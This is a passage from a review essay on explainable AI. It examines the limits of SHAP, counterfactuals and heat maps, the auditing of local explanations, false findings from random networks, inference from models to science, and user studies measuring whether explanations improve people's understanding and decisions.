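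All four kinds of account become informative under stronger conditions, gradients if the function is smooth enough, and SHAP scores, anchors and counterfactuals if the model is a tree of limited depth. Adding a guarantee about a whole neighbourhood, as in the last row of the table, can also make an account informative. If a lender promises that no smaller change would have worked, its counterfactual is informative even when the lender could be using any differentiable function. A lender that relies on an ordinary search program cannot make that promise, since the program may miss a smaller change.

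Günther and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that, without such assurances, nobody can deduce any tangible information from current local accounts. The applicant has learned that one particular application would succeed, and she can submit it. The theorem gives this fact no weight because a randomly drawn applicant has practically no chance of having exactly those figures. Günther and colleagues anticipate a similar objection, that a local account should only have to give information about its own decision. They reply that the methods all examine the model's behaviour on other inputs too, so the account ought to narrow down how the model could behave on them. This is a good reply for a regulator, who cares about other applicants, but a weaker one for the person who only wants the loan.

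The definition also classifies an account only as informative or not. Even an account that barely reduces the complexity counts as informative, and Günther and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how much an account reveals.

They state that their negative results extend to any number of uninformative accounts. If the lender could be using any rule, even a thousand queries don't determine its decision on any untested debt. But if it has a single limit somewhere between 0 and 100,000, ten queries that each halve the remaining range will locate that limit to within about 100. How much an auditor can learn by combining probes therefore depends heavily on what she can safely assume about the model's behaviour between them. Trained models are not arbitrary functions, and Günther and colleagues cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature. But the stray pocket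 that Laugel and colleagues found in a simple model is a reason to ask for evidence of smoothness rather than assume it.

### Shares of credit and nearby changes

SHAP scores don't determine what would happen if a feature changed, although people often use them to predict this. For example, the applicant earns 40 thousand, owes 20 thousand and scores −30. If the baseline is two customers with the same income, one who owes nothing and scores 10 and one who owes 10 thousand and scores 0, their average is 5, so SHAP gives her debt a share of −35. The calculation uses only the lender's scores at debts of 0, 10 and 20 thousand. Another lender's formula could give the same three scores, but −40 at a debt of 18 thousand and −20 at 22 thousand. SHAP would still give her debt a share of −35, although a little more debt would raise her score with that lender and lower it with the first.

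Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near a case. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

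Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and guesses whether the output responds to small changes in that feature. Sensitivity is her chance of being right when it does respond, and specificity is her chance of being right when it does not, each taken for the model on which she does worst. Under the theorem,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and somebody who ignores the score and tosses a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The plain gradient, which is cruder, answers this question perfectly if the changes are small enough.

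A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They compared the scores with a direct test, in which they made 20 copies of a case, moved one feature up or down by at most a tenth of its range, and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output, or at detecting whether the model was sensitive to a feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

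Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on their measure of patients' survival. A value of zero does not establish that a feature has no effect. In a model with one feature, it means only that the output for the case being explained equals the baseline average. The output may still change steeply if the feature's value rises or falls.

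The −35 is still the correct share of the difference from that baseline, but 20 runs of the model would directly answer a question about changes. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend that users define their question first, and they point out that running the model many times can outperform more elaborate methods.

### Checking accounts without access to the model

People who cannot run the model might pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. If a lender tells one customer that it refuses everyone who earns at most 40 thousand and owes more than 10 thousand, but another customer who fits that description got a loan, the explanation is false. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases this check needs.

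A local account can be treated as a region around a case and a simple rule meant to imitate the model inside that region. An auditor receives randomly drawn cases, each with the model's decision and the account of that decision, and cannot choose further inputs. She wants to estimate how often the accounts are seriously wrong, meaning that the rule and the model give different decisions for more than a chosen share of the cases in the region. The number of cases she needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. If a lender's account applies to a range that includes one customer in five, a hundred customers provide about twenty tests of its claim. If the range includes one in a million, a hundred customers will almost certainly provide no tests apart from the person who received the explanation.

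This limit applies even to accounts as simple as "everyone in this range gets the same answer", and no better analysis of the same data can avoid it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that works when the regions are large, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

The regions can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In one of their examples, all the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. Suppose a method explains a case on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies within some distance of it. The rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover at most a share of

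$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of all cases, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect something similar with photographs, since a heat map that fits one picture would hardly predict the model's answer to any other natural picture.

"Auditing Local Explanations is Hard" concludes that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. The argument is convincing for models with many inputs. The problem is less worrying for a lender whose rules cover many customers, and the paper accepts that anchors can be checked for tables with few columns. SHAP falls outside the paper's framework because it gives each input a share of credit, without a region or rule that anyone could test.

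The suggested remedy is to give an auditor more access. An authority that could submit invented applications within the stated range would not have to wait for real customers to apply. The invented applications would still have to be realistic, because a model can be built to detect unrealistic inputs and treat them differently, which is how LIME and SHAP were fooled.

### Findings from untrained networks

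In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. If a program runs 1,000 tests on pure noise and counts every result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it will report about 50 false findings.

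*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that research on neural networks has a more persistent form of the same problem. It collects cases in which methods returned plausible findings from networks with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for heat maps. In other studies, sparse autoencoders found seemingly meaningful features in untrained language models, and circuit searches found explanations in random networks.

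The paper's own experiments use a common technique in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property from a network's internal activity. (The technique is called probing, but it has nothing to do with counterfactual probes.) If the small classifier succeeds, they often conclude that the network has learned to represent the property. For a stricter test, the experiments repeated the whole procedure on 100 copies of each network with random weights. If *k* of *B* random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the probability of such a result arising by chance is estimated as

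$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

so even 20 random copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 5%, provided none of them matches the trained network.

The first experiment tested whether a small classifier could use the activity inside BERT, a language model, to tell if a film review was favourable. Every layer of the trained model gave results far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The random copies can do this well because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, and the classifier can learn which patterns go with favourable reviews. When the property was a word's part of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

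The third experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be read from a model's response to their names. The model's initial representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the later trained layers did significantly better than random ones. The comparison therefore exposes false findings and also separates what the trained layers contributed from what was already in the input.

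In the film review experiment, the classifier can read the reviewer's opinion from BERT's activity, but this does not show that BERT learned to represent opinions, because a random network would have produced a similar result. Comparing a model with random copies takes little compute and should be routine. It does not help when several incompatible explanations pass the same test, a harder problem that the paper calls non-identifiability.

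The paper gives the example of a tiny network with two internal units, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output still matches the input, and reports that A produces the output. Another switches off A and reports that B produces it. Both experiments are sound, and the two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one cannot settle the matter. Forcing either unit to 1 when the input is 0 can settle it, because the output then becomes 1. The account with only B cannot predict this when A is forced, and the account with only A cannot predict it when B is forced. Only the account with both units predicts both results.

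Adding experiments can rule out explanations but never add them, which is encouraging for people who combine many probes. In this example, though, the researchers knew which experiments would separate the explanations. In a large network, where a backup route may operate only on some inputs, finding those experiments is an unsolved problem. Until somebody finds them, researchers can accurately report only that "either A or B is enough", which is less satisfying than a circuit diagram.

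### From the model to the world

Scientists often study a model to learn about the phenomenon it represents. A biologist may train a network to predict a disease, find out which features it relies on, and conclude that those features play a part in the disease. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this conclusion does not follow, however accurate the network is and however faithful the account of it. Accuracy is how well the network's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the account matches the network. Neither shows whether the network works in the same way as the disease.

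In the first of three cases, DeGrave and two colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the X-ray. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, which used different markers. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps displayed the markers and signs of lung disease in the same way, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they knew where the X-rays came from and what radiologists look for.

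In the second case, the misleading cue accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose that at every hospital researchers can test, sick patients always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease would make identical predictions on all the available data, so no accuracy test could tell them apart. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one could reveal the difference. To get such a case, researchers would have to edit an X-ray or look for a ward where everybody lies the same way. Both approaches require knowledge about patients that is in neither the accuracy figures nor the account of the model.

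The third case has no misleading cue. Even a model that agrees with its subject on every input may reach its answers differently, just as two programs can both calculate 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, one by keeping a running product and the other by postponing every multiplication until it reaches the last number. A faithful description of one program would be false of the other. A scientist whose model happens to work like its subject would form a true belief, but Oh and Jin argue that she would be lucky, because a colleague with a model that works differently would have equally good evidence for a false belief.

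Scientists could try to build the right structure into the model, for example by allowing only connections that biologists already accept. Oh and Jin argue that this knowledge comes from the biologists, and that the model may still carry out each permitted step in its own way.

Their argument is sound for the first two cases, but the third proves less than they suggest. They define a phenomenon's structure as its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. If a model agreed with its subject on every input, including combinations that never occur naturally, a faithful account of the model would show which inputs affect the outcome. On the interventionist view of causes, that is causal knowledge, although it leaves out the steps in between. The practical lesson still holds, because confirming such complete agreement would require experiments, and collecting more naturally occurring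 cases would not be enough.

Oh and Jin still see a use for explaining models. They distinguish claims about how a phenomenon actually works from claims about how it could work, and accept that a faithful account of an accurate model can contribute to the second kind. Researchers must still compare such a claim with existing theory or find a way to test it. Schuster and Boge similarly allow that SHAP scores can sometimes point to possible causes, which researchers can then try to confirm.

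### Evidence that links a model to its subject

The distinction between possible and actual explanations comes partly from Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She thinks the main obstacle for scientists trying to understand a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the complexity that critics of opaque models blame.

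She starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of coins on a board to represent people of two races. A coin moved if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although no coin required a majority of its own kind. The model showed how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, but not that any real city had become segregated that way. Only later studies of people's actual preferences gave the idea some limited support. Knowing the path of every coin, or whether Schelling used a board or a computer, would not have helped to explain segregation in real cities.

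Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

- A melanoma classifier has a strong link to its subject, because doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer.
- Deep Patient, which predicts many diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
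- A network trained on photographs from a dating website has the weakest. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell gay from straight men with 91% accuracy, and women with 83%. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

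Sullivan argues that because the three networks are about equally opaque, the differences in what scientists can learn from them must come from the evidence linking each network to the phenomenon it models.

The comparison is persuasive, but Sullivan's melanoma example makes the problem look easier than it is. DeGrave and colleagues audited five other skin-cancer classifiers and found that some responded to hair on the surrounding skin and to the overall colour of the picture. Medical knowledge supports a link between a darker lesion and melanoma, but not between hair and melanoma. Scientists can't tell which link needs evidence until they know which cues a classifier uses. Sullivan accepts part of this point, since she requires a general idea of how the model works and thinks heat maps can help scientists reject a model that relies on an obvious proxy. But heat maps have a poor record of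 revealing less obvious cues, which suggests that opacity remains a larger obstacle than she allows.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022) that a greater risk of harm calls for stronger outside validation of a model and more openness about the inferences it makes. A biologist choosing her next experiment can therefore act on much weaker evidence than a hospital changing its treatment.

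### Judges and mugshots

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan show how an account of a model can lead to a discovery about its subject. They wanted to know what influences judges when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mugshot alone. The mugshot accounted for up to half of the variation they could predict in judges' decisions.

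To find out which features affected the network's predictions, they used a generative model to alter faces so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell, then showed people pairs of altered faces and asked what differed. One answer was that the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail looked better groomed, and another concerned how heavy or full the face was. Like the counterfactual images in the skin-cancer audit, these pictures are evidence that something in the altered faces affects the network, but they do not show what else it uses.

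At this point the two economists had only an account of a network. They then had other people rate real mugshots for the new features and compared the ratings with the judges' decisions. The features helped to predict the decisions, and neither demographic differences, such as race, nor facial traits that psychologists had already studied accounted for the result. This comparison supplied the outside evidence that Sullivan asks for, as do Oh and Jin.

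It also made the faithfulness of the pictures much less important. Even if the network had really relied on the lighting and the altered faces had misrepresented this, the ratings of real mugshots would still be related to the judges' decisions, because neither the ratings nor the decisions came from the network. A scientist can therefore get a good hypothesis from a poor account of a model, as long as she tests it on separate evidence. An applicant or a regulator needs a faithful account, because their question is about the model itself.

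The ratings still don't show whether grooming affects judges' decisions or only predicts them. A badly groomed defendant may have been sleeping rough, and a judge might jail him because he has no fixed address and seems unlikely to return to court. The same problem arises with the patients who always lie in a particular position. To test whether grooming itself matters, researchers could show judges the same case file with photographs that differ only in grooming, and see whether their decisions change. Anyone who wanted to retrain judges, or to advise defendants to shave before a hearing, would need that kind of evidence first.

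## Tests of whether people understand more

The largest recent summary of tests on people suggests that explanations help much less than their inventors hoped. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles about people making decisions with a model's help. People did clearly better with explained advice than with no help, but hardly better than with unexplained advice. Somebody can follow good advice without knowing how the model reached it, so researchers also use tests aimed more directly at understanding.

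### What the tests measure

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output on new inputs. For example, an examiner might ask whether the invented lender will approve somebody who earns 60 thousand and owes 15 thousand. The score is 60 − 22.5 − 30 = 7.5, so the lender approves. A participant who had learned only the surrogate rule "approve if debt is at most 10 thousand" would wrongly predict a refusal. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) combines this task with counterfactual simulation, in which participants change one fact about a case to get a different output. Both tasks apply the philosophers' idea of judging understanding by success.

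Naming the decisive factor is usually easier than predicting the model's decisions, since a person may know that debt caused a refusal without knowing how much debt is too much. Spotting a model's errors requires some knowledge of the subject as well as the model. Researchers also measure how often people get the right answer when they have the model's advice. Hospitals care most about this measure, but it is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who always copies a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time.

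To show that explanations help, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the model's outputs without the explanations, because people can learn a good deal from outputs alone. The husky experiment had no such group. People's ratings of their own understanding cannot replace these measures, because the ratings often don't match what people can do.

### How much explanations improve decisions

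Haag expresses each effect as a standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean score with explanations} - \text{mean score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Across studies with 7,706 participants, people did 0.09 standard deviations better with explained advice than with unexplained advice, and 0.52 better than with no help. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, those gains are about 1.4 points and nearly 8 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

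The true gain may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers had not reported how they assigned people to groups. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, and a gain of 0.05 could be chance. Counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02 and scores for individual features 0.11, but the difference between types of explanation could also be chance.

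An average effect near zero can include some explanations that help and others that harm. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

One of the larger positive results comes from Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*. They asked 4,302 people online to judge whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw a simple program's prediction, and some also saw the words that prediction was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers took the majority answer of at least three people for each sentence.

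The explanations helped most with sentences that people working alone had got wrong. When the program was right about such a sentence, the majority was right 89% of the time with an explanation and 76% without. When the program was wrong too, the figures were 50% and 25%, so the explanations did more than persuade people to copy the program. A reader who learns that the program relied on the word "normal" can check whether the sentence contains "not normal". This helps, but the benefit may come from reading the sentence more carefully rather than from understanding the program. Genc and colleagues also conclude that explanations help more when the program is confident, but their regression shows the opposite.

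### Predicting what a model will do

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation to test how accurate a heat map has to be. Their 200 participants saw jagged curves that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. For one group, a heat map highlighted the right part of the curve. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was correct. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

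| Share of highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a map that was 70% correct was nearly useless. The gap between 100% and 85% could be chance. Even with fully correct maps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the rest stayed near chance. The map showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley meant the other. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could name the rule. Some of the others may have learned to recognise the pattern without being able to describe it, like Lipton's scientist with her machine.

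Baer and colleagues built the classifier, so they knew what a correct map was. But every group saw a map, so the experiment does not show whether maps are better than no map. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) had tested that with a real network. It asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, all participants saw 12 similar ones and how the network had classified them. Half also saw heat maps of those examples, made with LRP.

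Participants with heat maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without. The difference is only just statistically significant, and both scores are below the 71% that anyone would have got by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, people predicted the network's correct detections well (79.4%) but did worse than chance when it reported an animal that was not there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). They seem to have expected the network's answers to match what they saw in the photographs themselves.

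The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network used. Among people who saw maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map could highlight, such as legs and ears, compared with 55% among people who didn't. People who saw maps also mentioned background and colour less. If the network was relying on the lighting, the maps may have drawn attention away from it.

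Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on film reviews and tabular data, with 32 students who had some training in computer science or statistics. LIME helped the students predict the model's outputs on tabular data, and a method that showed similar past cases helped them predict how the output would change when an input was altered. Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from the other methods.

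van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people to imagine that they had diabetes and were getting advice from a computer on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw no explanations. Another saw rules, such as one giving the temperatures at which the advice would change. A third saw pairs of past cases, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right. After 18 practice cases, everybody predicted the computer's advice in 30 new situations and named the decisive factor. The rules made people much better at naming the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

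### Whether single cases are enough

Páez cites the insulin experiment as evidence for Buijsman's view that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. He describes the rules as coming without counterfactuals, but each rule gave a change that would have led to different advice. This made the rules closer to Wachter and colleagues' proposal than the pairs of examples, which were real past cases. The rules also gave people exact thresholds, which are generalisations, and people still did not predict significantly better. One reason may be that six factors affected the advice and people had only 18 practice cases, an average of three per factor.

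There is also evidence that counterfactuals can improve predictions. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports two 2023 experiments by Warren and colleagues, in which more than 330 people predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. Counterfactuals that changed a category, such as from yes to no, were easier to interpret than those that mixed categories with numbers. Lim and colleagues (2009) found that, compared with no explanation, people performed better when told why a system had acted, why it had not acted differently or how to change its output.

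Buijsman's reading is still plausible, because people who predict well from counterfactuals may be generalising from them. But these experiments mostly compare formats, so they do not show what participants inferred from each case. Researchers could test his reading by giving two groups the same counterfactuals in different orders. One group could see the lender's debt limits at incomes of 40, 70 and 120 thousand one after another, while the other sees them scattered among unrelated cases. If Buijsman is right, the first group should predict better.

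### Noticing when the model is wrong

An experiment with a very simple model suggests that understanding a model does not necessarily help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, and some participants could see the weight it gave each one. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that the 1,250 lay participants predicted the formula's output better when it used fewer facts and they could see the weights. They add that predicting the output took only simple arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to complex models.

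The formula priced an unusual flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high, and people who could see the formula's weights were less likely to correct the error. The extra figures may have distracted them. This is a problem for Rudin's policy of using only readable models, because the formula was as readable as a model can be. A user who can follow a calculation may not notice when its result is absurd, though under her policy an expert could still inspect the model in advance.

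In a second experiment with 45 other people, van der Waa and colleagues made the insulin advice wrong a third of the time. Participants got feedback during practice, so they could learn when to ignore the advice. Those who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but did not make significantly more correct decisions.

People trained in machine learning can also misread explanations of models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools, one based on SHAP, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the charts too much. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was ready to use.

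The most worrying test was a randomised trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), in which 457 doctors and other hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a sound model in some cases, and in others from a model that the researchers had biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps.

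| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and even that could be chance. Heat maps would therefore do little to protect a hospital's patients from a biased model. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people with heat maps did not clearly reject a faulty model. Results were better with the radiology sentences, perhaps because checking a highlighted word against the sentence around it is easier than interpreting a bright patch on an X-ray.

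### The illusion of understanding

People often think they understand something until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after asking people to explain everyday devices such as zips. Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP scores for single predictions to work out how a model behaved in general. They observed 40 people in supervised sessions and another 107 online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

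Explanations can make people think they understand a model better than they do. In the first insulin experiment, people who saw rules rated their understanding higher than people who saw no explanation, but they did not predict the advice significantly better. Across all participants, the correlation between self-rated understanding and correct predictions was −0.007, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

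The experiment with jagged curves suggests that users are unlikely to recognise a misleading heat map from how well they feel they understand the AI. Among participants given fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and those who rated their understanding higher tended to predict somewhat better. In the two groups with the worst maps, about 40% still agreed, although these groups predicted little better than chance and their ratings were almost unrelated to their scores.

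Low self-ratings of understanding are no more reliable than high ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals about loan decisions reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw no explanation. They may have been more confused, or the counterfactuals may have made them notice how little they knew.

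Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. This result can't be compared directly with Haag's 0.09 because the two figures measure different things. But if explanations raise trust while barely improving decisions, people will sometimes trust a model more without getting better at telling when it is wrong.

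### How often anyone checks

Most new methods are published without being tested on people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found that only 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations (31%) included user studies. Many of these studies compared counterfactuals in general with giving no explanation. Of 100 papers that presented a particular method, only seven compared it with another method in a user study.

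In experiments by Förster and colleagues, cited by Keane and colleagues, people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed one. This casts doubt on designers' usual preference for changing as few features as possible, which partly guided Wachter and colleagues' choice of distance formula. But the experiments only collected ratings, so they do not show which kind people understood better.

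A newer count, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), covers explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found 18,254 papers in a large database, of which only 128, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search could find a user study only if the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation". Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers that put the share at one in five. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies of just one type of explanation, heat maps, which also suggests that the search missed many. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested people. Their count does not separate counterfactual methods from others, so it cannot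 be used to tell whether Keane and colleagues' 31% has risen or fallen.

Researchers usually calculate scores instead of testing people, such as how few features a counterfactual changes or how close it is to the original case. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard scores of this kind with people's ratings on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied greatly between datasets. But a score that disagrees with people's ratings could still predict how well they understand a model, because the ratings are a poor guide to understanding. To find out whether a score is worth improving, researchers should vary only the property it measures and test how well people predict the model, as Baer and colleagues did with the accuracy of heat maps.
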